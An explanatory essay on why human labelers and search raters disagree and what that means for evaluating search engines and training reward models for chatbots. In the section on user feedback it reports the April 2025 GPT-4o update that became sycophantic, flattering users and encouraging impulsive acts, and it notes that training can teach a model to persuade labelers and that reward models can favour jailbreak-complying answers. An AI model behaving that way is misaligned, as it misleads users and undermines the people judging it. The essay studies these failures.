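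The limit of 0.81 isn't firm either, because it comes from averaging two people's grades. An average of 20 people's grades might match the original judgments better, since individual quirks would cancel out. A system that had learned what most searchers mean could then legitimately score above 0.81. People also did better than the search systems on another measure. Among judged passages, the human rankings based on average grades put 86% of the relevant ones in the first 100, compared with 65% to 69% for the systems. A collection can therefore stop being useful as a test of the first ten results but still be useful for testing whether a system finds all the relevant passages.

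### Comparing language models

The TREC findings suggest that labelers can disagree about many individual answers and still identify the better of two language models, provided that they judge both models on the same large set of prompts and their quirks don't consistently favor one of them. The findings don't offer the same reassurance about training on disputed labels or using a model as the judge.

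Absolute scores are much less dependable than rankings. Suppose one group of labelers calls 82% of a model's answers acceptable in March, and another group calls 78% of its successor's answers acceptable in June. The new model may be worse, or the new labelers may be stricter. The developer can find out by having the June labelers grade a mix of both models' answers without telling them which model wrote each one.

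This precaution matters more for language models than for search engines. Two search engines often return the same document, so a strict assessor who rejects it penalizes both. Language models almost always write different answers, so a labeler who is strict about medical advice may penalize only the model that gives some. Having one labeler compare both answers removes the effect of general strictness, but not the effect of a preference for one model's style. If labelers like long answers, the wordier model has an advantage on every prompt, and adding prompts makes the wrong result look more certain.

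A single prompt shows very little about which model is better, and a small group of prompts can also mislead. A test with 500 prompts might include only 12 about medicine. Even if the overall result is reliable, it doesn't show that the winner gives better medical answers, and 12 prompts are too few to settle that question. The developer may need far more than 500 prompts to tell two closely matched models apart, or may have to report a tie.

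Developers can check how much a result depends on the labelers without paying for every judgment twice. Ordinary significance tests account for the choice of prompts but treat the labelers as fixed, so they understate the uncertainty. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimated the effect of changing assessors from second opinions on just 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant documents per topic. This worked almost as well as having a second assessor judge everything. A developer could similarly send a random sample of answers to a second group of labelers and use the disagreements between the groups to estimate how often the models would swap ranks if the labelers changed. The second group should differ from the first in background or training, because comparing labelers who share a bias won't reveal it.

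## Does disagreement matter more when ratings train a model?

Assessors can disagree about many documents without much effect on how search systems rank, but their disagreement may still matter when the judgments are used to train a model. TREC's *Assessor Opinions*, a slide from the 2001 conference, lists the effect of errors on training as a remaining concern. According to the slide, forcing assessors to agree would not solve the problem of differing opinions, because people who use a real system won't care about TREC's guidelines.

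### Learning from the wrong assessor

Search researchers later measured that effect. *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (Webber and Pickens, 2013) examined classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort documents into relevant and irrelevant. Lawyers use them in e-discovery, where the person who labels the examples may not be the authoritative assessor, the person whose idea of relevance counts. The study compared classifiers trained on the authoritative assessor's labels with classifiers trained on someone else's, and scored both against the authoritative assessor's judgments.

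The substitute labels made the classifiers significantly worse at deciding whether a document was relevant. They did less damage to rankings, where the software orders documents by likely relevance. Even so, a reader working down the list had to go 25% deeper on average to find as many relevant documents, for example through about 10,000 documents instead of 8,000.

A lawyer can make up for a mediocre ranking by reading further down the list, but a chatbot user usually sees only one answer.

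Metrikov, Pavlu and Aslam (2012) had studied the same problem for ranking in *Impact of assessor disagreement on ranking performance*. A system can reproduce one assessor's judgments perfectly and still lose points when another assessor grades it. Parry and colleagues had a TREC collection judged again and estimated a limit of 0.81, which reflects the same problem.

### A vote of 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this vote best when A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But very different groups of 100 labelers could produce the same vote:

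- All 100 lean slightly toward A and would each choose it six times out of ten.
- Sixty firmly prefer A, and 40 just as firmly prefer B.
- Twenty check the facts and always choose A, while the other 80 click at random.

The reward model gets the same training signal from all three groups. The first group would hardly mind which answer the model learned to give. In the second, 40 people would be unhappy with A. In the third, A is the better answer, and the developer should want a much larger gap.

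Asking everyone to judge the same pair again would help tell the groups apart. Labelers in the first group would repeat their choice 52% of the time, and those in the third 60% of the time. The two firm camps would always repeat theirs. Developers rarely have this information, because most labelers see a pair only once.

Training can also exaggerate a narrow majority among labelers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome of training. The model's new odds of choosing A over B are its original odds multiplied by exp(β × gap). The number β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its earlier behavior. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A, which gives a gap of 0.41, and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. After training, it chooses A 60% of the time when β is 1,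 88% when β is 5, and 98% when β is 10.

Before training, many developers keep only the majority's choice, so a 60-40 vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

### How the votes add up

With more than two answers, which one wins can depend on how labelers' preferences are counted. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

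Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home. Answer A firmly recommends renting, B lists considerations on both sides, and C is a clumsier paraphrase of B. Of 100 labelers, 55 rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. If A and B were the only answers, A would get the higher score, 55 to 45. With C included, A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 72.5%, because every labeler prefers B to C. B now gets the highest score, although no labeler has changed their mind about A and B.

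If the developer had first reduced each comparison to the majority's choice, A would have won, since it beats both others. A seemingly technical data-cleaning step can therefore change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, which critics say rewards blandness. They also warn that near-duplicates like C are common, because language models often produce the same answer in different words.

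The rule also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 who like A falsely said that C was better than B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. This would take coordination, but a single labeler with strong views could lower B's average slightly.

A vote also doesn't record how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which makes its answers slightly more useful to most customers but means that some poorer students never hear about money they need.

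### What labelers disagree about

Public preference datasets used to come with one label per pair, which made disagreement between labelers impossible to study. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if labelers disagreed about which answer was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

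They then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example of a disputed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Two ways of obeying "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
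| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| The model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government |
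| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways to challenge a prejudiced question |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two doubtful algorithms for a mathematics problem |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Classifying the causes was partly a matter of judgment, and when three of the researchers did it separately, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Their classification may also understate carelessness, because a labeler who picks at random between a long answer and a short one looks the same as one who prefers short answers.

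Research on search has produced evidence of both kinds. Grossman and Cormack found that most of the overturned e-discovery judgments they reread were plain mistakes. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) used crowd workers' written reasons for their judgments to study why they had disagreed with TREC's assessors. Many of the workers' judgments seemed valid, and in many cases the TREC assessor had made the error. Without the written reasons, the researchers might easily have blamed the workers.

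Some developers of reward models still treat disagreement mainly as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public datasets ranges from small to nearly 50%. Labels that were wrong half the time would be no better than coin tosses, so a figure that high more likely means that the method counts some honest differences as errors, especially since the paper also describes disagreement as more likely on complex or ambiguous prompts.

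### What reward models learn from disputed pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on pooled ratings can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split if the developer keeps every vote, because an even split implies no gap between the two responses' scores and unanimity implies a large one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooled training leaves the model unable to make this distinction, and in practice that is close to true.

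Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority choices in MultiPref and tested it on new pairs. On average, it gave its favored answer a 79% chance of being preferred when labelers agreed, and 80% when they disagreed. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model was less confident in both cases but no better at identifying which pairs people would disagree about.

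*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of social media posts, found a similar problem in a simpler task. Models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where people disagreed most. The evidence covers one dataset and one family of models, and the paper presents the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis.

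### Labels without a preference behind them

Keeping every vote assumes that each one expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot, using whatever is on their minds.

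The researchers looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 44 cases, someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers attributed 25 of these to having no real opinion and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. The 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't show how much preference data is meaningless.

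Ratings also varied with the wording of the prompt. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one labeler gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing the least consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But a labeler who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering by consistency may also remove people who are sincerely more lenient. The researchers leave open whether filtering would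 improve a reward model.

### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

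The researchers use the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also took in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either date can be a reasonable answer, and someone from Sabah may have good reason to prefer the later one.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-backed answers, which is close to the observed 79%. The observed figure therefore shows that participants often found several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden, but it can't show that the answers reflected different cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that.

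### Which disagreements can guidelines reduce?

Asking labelers for a quotation is a more promising way to reduce carelessness than adding rules. Labelers with no real opinion need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Guidelines can tell labelers when to call a tie or skip a pair.

Instructions help more with ambiguous prompts, if they supply the missing context. In a pilot for the TREC study, Parry and colleagues found that assessors had trouble with "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or to the film. A preference guideline could have labelers rank the likely meanings, as raters do under Google's manual, or the task could show them the earlier conversation.

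Ambiguous criteria are easier still to fix. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can be consistent, so repeating the questions won't reveal the misunderstanding, but a definition with a few examples can remove much of it. For conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends guidelines specific to each policy and separate labels for individual rules. It also suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labelers whose standards drift.

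When labelers form preferences on the spot, guidelines can set out what to consider and in what order. Their choices will be more consistent, but they will depend more on the judgment of whoever wrote the guidelines.

When labelers disagree because their values differ, a rule can remove the disagreement from the data without changing anyone's mind. If guidelines tell labelers to prefer a refusal whenever a request mentions weapons, those who disagree can still follow the rule. The people who later use the model haven't read the rule and may also disagree with it. A high agreement rate shows that labelers understood the policy, but it doesn't show that the public supports it.

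Guidelines can create disagreement when labelers are given different ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of it has no information about which instructions a labeler followed, so the two sets of labels can conflict even if every labeler did exactly as asked.

### One answer or several?

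A search engine can often serve several interpretations of a query at once. For "target", it can show both the retailer's website and the nearest store on one page. Search researchers have also proposed measures that accept disagreement instead of removing it. In *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation*, Maddalena, Roitero and colleagues (2017) keep several judgments of each document. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) treats differences between assessors and users as natural and includes them in the score.

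A chatbot can sometimes do something similar within a single answer. Giving both 1957 and 1963, with a sentence on what happened in each year, should satisfy nearly everyone who asks about Malaysia. When there are too many possible readings, or they differ too much, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. But the user then has to wait for an answer, and evaluators may not reward the question. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a language model acting as judge scored answers that covered several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions at 6.94. Guidelines should therefore specify when a question is the better response, or training may teach the model not to ask.

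Neither approach settles the most common dispute in the table, because an answer can't be both long and short. Personalization works well for this kind of difference, because a user's taste for short answers affects nobody else. It works less well for safety, since a person who wants dangerous instructions shouldn't get them just because some labelers would have approved.

There is a good case for one fixed standard on safety. A developer might decide, for example, that the model should refuse whenever anyone considers it unsafe to comply. That rule would probably cause many needless refusals, but users could learn what to expect and critics would have a specific rule to object to. If the developer instead trains on raters' divided votes, the model's behavior depends on who happened to be hired and how the software combined their choices. A few dozen contractors don't represent the public,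 so preserving their disagreement isn't necessarily fairer than setting one standard.

The votes are worth keeping because they show where a standard is needed. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that estimates both an answer's average score and how much people's opinions of it vary. On MultiPref, it predicted labelers' choices about 66% of the time, as accurately as the ordinary model. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it identified the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help choose which pairs a policy team should look at, but not to replace asking people.

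Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar model to make training more cautious. They marked down answers whose possible scores varied widely, which greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred answers that complied with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so they tend to produce answers on which labels conflict.

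Other methods keep only the milder disagreements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes filtering out logically inconsistent labels and then modeling differences in how good people think an answer is. In its example, two labelers agree on which answer is better, but one rates the worse answer "normal" and the other rates it "bad". The example gives little guidance on what to do when labelers disagree about which answer is better.

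Votes are also expensive, and a few per pair show little about how divided people are. If the public is split 60-40, three randomly chosen labelers will still be unanimous 28% of the time. If 95% of people agree, three labelers will be divided about 14% of the time, even if nobody misreads the answers. A developer on a limited budget might collect ten or more votes on a sample of pairs, chosen to cover the subjects where values are most likely to differ, and one vote on the rest. A developer who keeps the individual votes can still train on a single standard, and can change that standard later without paying for all the labels again.

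## What do raters miss, and do users' reactions reveal it?

Extra votes can show that labelers disagree, but not that they all lack the same knowledge. Ten people who know nothing about cardiology may all prefer the wrong answer to a question about heart medicine. Google's staff worried about similar gaps in what search raters know, and the US government's antitrust case made some of their internal presentations public.

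### Where raters go wrong

Much of this evidence comes from Douglas Oard, a University of Maryland professor who studies search and testified for the plaintiffs. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, quoted a 2018 presentation in which Google staff noted that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular anything is. In a 2021 document, staff added that raters sometimes undervalue recent results for queries that need them, because they don't pay enough attention to freshness or don't know what was happening when someone typed the query. Oard was arguing that data on users' behavior is valuable, so he had reason to stress raters' limits, but these criticisms came from Google staff.

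Oard explained raters' limits in court testimony, recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *U.S.A. et al v Google LLC* (2023). He has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and told the lawyer questioning him that he could probably type a query she couldn't judge well, and that she could do the same to him. Raters are also adults, who don't always understand what younger people are looking for, and training doesn't remove these limits.

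The weakness on popularity matters because Google's manual asks raters to decide which meaning of a query is dominant. That is easy for "apple", but much harder for the name of a singer only teenagers know.

Oard illustrated freshness with the query "nice pictures". People who type it usually want attractive pictures, but after a terrorist attack in Nice, France, many wanted pictures from the city. Google's Instant Glue system detects such changes from the last 24 hours of users' behavior, with a delay of about ten minutes. A rater who sees the query two weeks later and has forgotten the attack would mark down the results that people wanted. Telling raters the date helps, but they would still have to remember what people knew that day and ignore what they themselves have learned since.

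Google's manual already tells raters to prefer current information when a query calls for it, so here they need facts more than another rule. The task could show them when the person searched and what was in the news. Preference labelers need the same help with a prompt such as "Is the airport open?"

Raters can also judge only what the task shows them. Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, testified that the company had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments with results laid out for phones. Yet Google staff wrote in 2020 that Google was only comparable to Microsoft's Bing on desktop computers. Oard's slides include another case from that year, in which two ways of comparing the search engines gave very different results, though raters could have followed the manual perfectly both times. When Google captured whole pages of results for raters, Bing didn't know the user's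 location, and Google looked much better. When raters opened live pages, both engines knew the location, but Bing showed maps and listings while Google showed only plain links.

A rater who grades one result at a time will also miss qualities of the whole page of results, such as the variety of topics it covers. Google's *Ranking for Research*, the 2018 presentation that Oard quoted, lists 18 aspects of search quality, including privacy, social fairness and the health of the web.

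Oard still did not recommend doing without raters. He thought they were particularly good at judging page quality, because people can learn that specific task. Checking a site's reputation takes patience and a method that a manual can teach, but no manual can teach raters enough about every subject people search for.

### How much expertise a judge needs

Bailey and colleagues' 2008 study helps separate knowledge of a subject from knowledge of what the searcher wanted. Science communicators at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, wrote the search topics and had both kinds of knowledge. Other experts in the same work hadn't written the topics, so they had to infer what the writers meant. The non-experts had neither kind of knowledge.

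Agreement on individual documents was low among all three groups, but only the non-experts' judgments changed the ranking of the search systems. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than having written the topic, at least for comparing systems. Bailey and colleagues preferred the topic authors' judgments when available.

In Wang's e-discovery study, by contrast, law students found no more of the relevant documents than library students did. Legal training may have added little because the guidelines told both groups what to look for and the documents were mostly ordinary business correspondence. Guideline writers should ask what knowledge a labeler needs to see that an answer is wrong, which isn't always expertise in the prompt's subject. For example, a labeler doesn't need medical training to notice that a diet plan includes peanuts when the user has mentioned a peanut allergy.

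### What clicks can show

Unlike raters, users know what they meant by a query, and Google records what they click. In *Unified Click Prediction*, a presentation for fellow Google engineers, Lehman (2016) judged that a million IS ratings were more than enough to adjust the main settings of the ranking but gave only a "low-resolution picture" of how people use search results. About 100 billion clicks gave a much clearer picture, because a pattern that appears in only a few ratings may appear in hundreds of thousands of clicks.

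His example was "dvm", which stands for Doctor of Veterinary Medicine. Click data showed that Google ranked pages with "dvm" in the title too low for queries beginning with "dr". Presumably many people who typed those queries were looking for a particular vet. A set of 15,000 queries that Google used for ratings contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. Even if raters had judged the couple of examples perfectly, there were too few to learn a reliable rule from.

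The same limit affects training. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, an article on Nayak's testimony, reports that Google can't train RankBrain, one of its machine-learning ranking systems, on rater data alone. Google trains it on clicks and queries, then fine-tunes it on IS ratings. According to an internal document quoted in the article, DeepRank, another such system, can learn the common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not nearly all the world knowledge needed to capture what users prefer.

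However, more clicks don't always help. Google's Navboost system stores past clicks and uses them as one of many signals for ranking pages. In 2017 Google cut Navboost's data from 18 months of clicks to 13. Nayak testified that this made no meaningful difference to search quality and let Google process the data faster. Oard replied that extra data helps less as the amount grows but still helps, and that it helps more with rare queries.

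### Why Google doesn't just follow them

Lehman wrote that showing people what they want to click is close to the right goal for a search engine, but not quite. Pursuing it alone would promote click bait, pornography and appealing pages unrelated to the query, and would push official pages down. He compared this to cheating by memorizing the material instead of understanding it. He proposed predicting clicks, boosting the results people were likely to choose, and then patching the resulting problems with relevance and page quality.

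Nayak gave the US District Court for the District of Columbia a similar reason for relying on raters even though Google already had live traffic. People click on an enticing headline to find out what it is about, even if the page is worthless. Google had noticed that page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks", by which he meant that small improvements in quality tended to make the results of live experiments slightly worse. If Google moves click bait down the page, some users still go looking for it, and this counts as a loss in the experiment. Nayak said this applied only to marginal changes, and he believed that better pages were good for search in the long term.

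Clicks mislead in other ways. Older pages have had more time to collect them, so a ranking that follows clicks too closely goes stale. Rare queries get few clicks, so one accidental click can have a large effect. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) records Nayak's view that clicks are easy to manipulate.

A link's position also affects how often people click it. An early Google signal compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it. For "currency conversion", the top link may get more clicks than the one below because it is on top. If Google had ranked the links by those clicks, the top one would have stayed there whether or not it was better, so an engineer had to correct the signal for position. Google's live experiments reduce the problem by mixing results from the current and proposed rankings into one list,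 as Nayak explained in the afternoon session (the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023)). Google then uses clicks to work out which ranking supplied the better results. But mixing the lists doesn't remove the advantage of a misleading headline.

Clicks also need interpreting. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a staff presentation that became a trial exhibit, suggests that when somebody clicks on three results, all three are probably poor, because people try several results when a query is hard. Google's engineers learn such patterns by starting with a small amount of data in which they already know what is good, such as raters' grades, and seeing how users behave toward good and bad results. An error that raters consistently make can therefore affect how Google interprets clicks.

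Ratings also let Google test a change quickly without showing a bad version to the public. Most proposed changes only reorder results or add a few new ones, so Google can reuse existing grades for all but the new results.

### Does a higher rating mean a more useful search engine?

None of this proves that raters' scores track what helps users. Google's staff had long believed the scores did, "almost as an article of faith" in Nayak's words, and eventually ran experiments to check. They used how much people searched as a proxy for helpfulness, reasoning that people would search more often and for more purposes if search helped them more.

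The experiments linked higher IS to greater use of search. Nayak found this remarkable because users don't know when Google changes its ranking, yet they seemed to notice "subliminally" that it had improved. The presentation includes an estimate of what would happen if IS fell by one point, about twice the loss from dropping Wikipedia, but Google's lawyers redacted the estimate.

Within the range the experiments covered, usage changed in proportion to IS. The data scientists cautioned that this might not hold for larger changes. If search became much worse, for example, Google might lose far more traffic than that proportion would suggest.

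Usage is also an imperfect proxy, because a person who doesn't find an answer may search again, so bad results can temporarily increase the number of searches. Outsiders also can't tell whether the effect is large enough to matter for an ordinary launch, because its size is secret.

The study doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that better pages get fewer clicks, because the two measure different things. A live experiment records how users react to the results in front of them, whereas the study measured whether people used search more. Someone may click on a trashy headline today but stop trusting the search engine after enough disappointments. IS also reflects relevance, which could account for most of the benefit in the study, so the study doesn't show that improving page quality alone makes people search more.

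### When users liked the wrong model

OpenAI learned how misleading users' reactions can be when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

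OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs data may not have been the main cause.

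The warning signs before the release were faint. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model felt its behavior was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to these testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

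A written standard can't prevent a bad release if nobody checks the model against it. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

People often ask a question because they don't know the subject, so they can't easily tell whether a confident answer is right. This limits what a thumbs-up can show, though it should still be more informative than a click, because the user has at least read the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be delighted with an encouraging reply and learn only months later that it was bad advice. Labelers who don't know the subject have much the same problem, and training can make it worse if the model learns to persuade them.

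Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy to its evaluations and let volunteers try some updates early. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI published scores from its own sycophancy test, on which lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052.

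Google had long accepted that a good change might lose clicks, and OpenAI's new policy allows it to reject a model that users like. Both companies still find users' reactions valuable, and Microsoft has used searchers' feedback to check relevance labels made by a language model. Such feedback is most useful for finding answers to examine more closely. A developer could send an expert a sample of answers that got a thumbs-down, along with some that got a thumbs-up, since users won't complain about errors they don't notice.

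### Contractors outside their field

The experts who receive such answers have to know the subject, which companies don't always require of labelers. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the instructions for contractors who rated Gemini's answers through GlobalLogic. They could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they could no longer skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge, and had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if the prompt or answer was missing or contained harmful material that required special consent.

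One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. The prompts could be about subjects such as cardiology or rare diseases.

Google replied that raters do a wide range of work and give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Google's point about style is fair, since a person with no medical training can tell whether an explanation is well organized. But averaging ratings doesn't help with accuracy if most raters find the same wrong answer convincing.

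In 2025, the Guardian reported similar complaints from people who rate Gemini and AI Overviews. One worker had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and worried about a patient who might read them. Another had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics despite knowing neither subject. Google gave much the same reply as before. These few accounts show that some workers felt unable to follow their instructions, but not how common such tasks are or whether the workers' ratings made any answer worse.

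### Skip it, look it up or ask an expert

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a certain blood pressure drug. Answer A is friendly and clear, and says yes. Answer B is awkwardly written and warns of a possible interaction. A labeler with no medical training can see that A is better written but doesn't know which is right. Under the revised Gemini instructions, the labeler would rate the writing and add a note. That works if the developer keeps the style rating separate and has someone else check accuracy. If the labeler can only pick an overall winner, they will probably choose A. The reward model is then trained to score A higher, and the note has no effect unless the developer reads it or uses it to filter the data.

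Guidelines could instead give accuracy its own scale with a "can't judge" option. The labeler would still rate the writing, and a pharmacist would only need to check the medical claim. Nobody should combine the two ratings into a single preference until the pharmacist has answered, because good writing can't compensate for dangerous advice.

Looking something up makes sense when a reliable source can settle the question and the labeler can understand that source. Checking the date of an election takes a minute. For the ibuprofen question, an official drug label might be enough if it plainly mentions the interaction, but not if the answer depends on the patient's kidneys. The guidelines should specify which sources count, and labelers should record the one they used so a reviewer can check it. Labelers also need enough time, because a contractor with ten minutes for a task can't verify a dozen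 claims and will have to guess at some.

Skipping works best when the task goes to someone else. Otherwise, hard subjects gradually disappear from the data. If 50 of 1,000 prompts concern heart disease and labelers skip 45 of them, the reward model learns about heart disease from only five pairs, judged by people who felt confident but may not know the subject well. It helps to ask labelers why they skipped, because a task skipped for lack of knowledge needs an expert, while one skipped because the user's intent was unclear needs more context or a better prompt.

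Labelers also need to be able to skip without losing money. If a company pays only for completed ratings, or fires people who skip too often, labelers will guess regardless of the guidelines. A developer can check for this by mixing in a few answers with errors that only a specialist would notice. If generalists rate these answers instead of skipping them or looking them up, they are probably guessing on other specialist prompts too.

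Experts are expensive, so they are best reserved for questions where a mistake could do serious harm or where a generalist can't interpret the available sources. They can also write checklists for other labelers. A pharmacist might list the warnings that any acceptable answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure must contain, and a generalist could then check a hundred answers against the list. The generalist would still miss errors the pharmacist hadn't anticipated, so the pharmacist should also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

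## What did web publishers do with the ranking signal and the published manual?

Raters and users can mislead a search engine by accident, but many web publishers try to do it deliberately because a higher rank brings more visitors and more money. Trying to raise a page's rank is called search engine optimization (SEO), and much of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results showed definite signs of optimization.

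A search engine can't measure usefulness directly, so its software relies on proxies, which are properties it can detect and that useful pages tend to have. Publishers who know about a proxy can often add it to a page without making the page more useful.

### Faking words and links

The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) lists three basic signals that Google uses to judge whether a page matches a query: the links to it, the words in it, and users' clicks.

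Words are the easiest ranking signal to fake, because the publisher writes them. Google's early ranking resembled BM25, a standard formula that gives a page more credit the more often it uses the words of the query. Each repetition adds less credit than the one before but still adds some, so publishers filled pages with search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing. Google's example is a paragraph that works "app store credit" into nearly every sentence. Some publishers hid the extra words from visitors by printing them in white on a white background. Google's spam policies forbid both practices. Software looks for violations, human reviewers check some sites, and an offending site can rank lower or not appear in results at all.

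Links are harder to fake because they come from other people's sites. PageRank, one of Google's original signals, treated a link as a kind of recommendation. Publishers responded by buying links, trading them, and using programs to post them in forums. One of Google's examples is a comment that thanks everyone for the great information and ends with links for "best pizza san diego". Link spam is probably the most common forbidden tactic, according to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*.

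Google allows sites to sell links, since advertising depends on them, as long as the page's code marks each one as sponsored so that it earns no ranking credit. Kim described PageRank in 2025 as a measure of a page's distance from a known good source. By that measure, a thousand links from obscure sites should count for less than one from a trusted site. PageRank now feeds into a broader quality score.

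### Content farms and the Panda update

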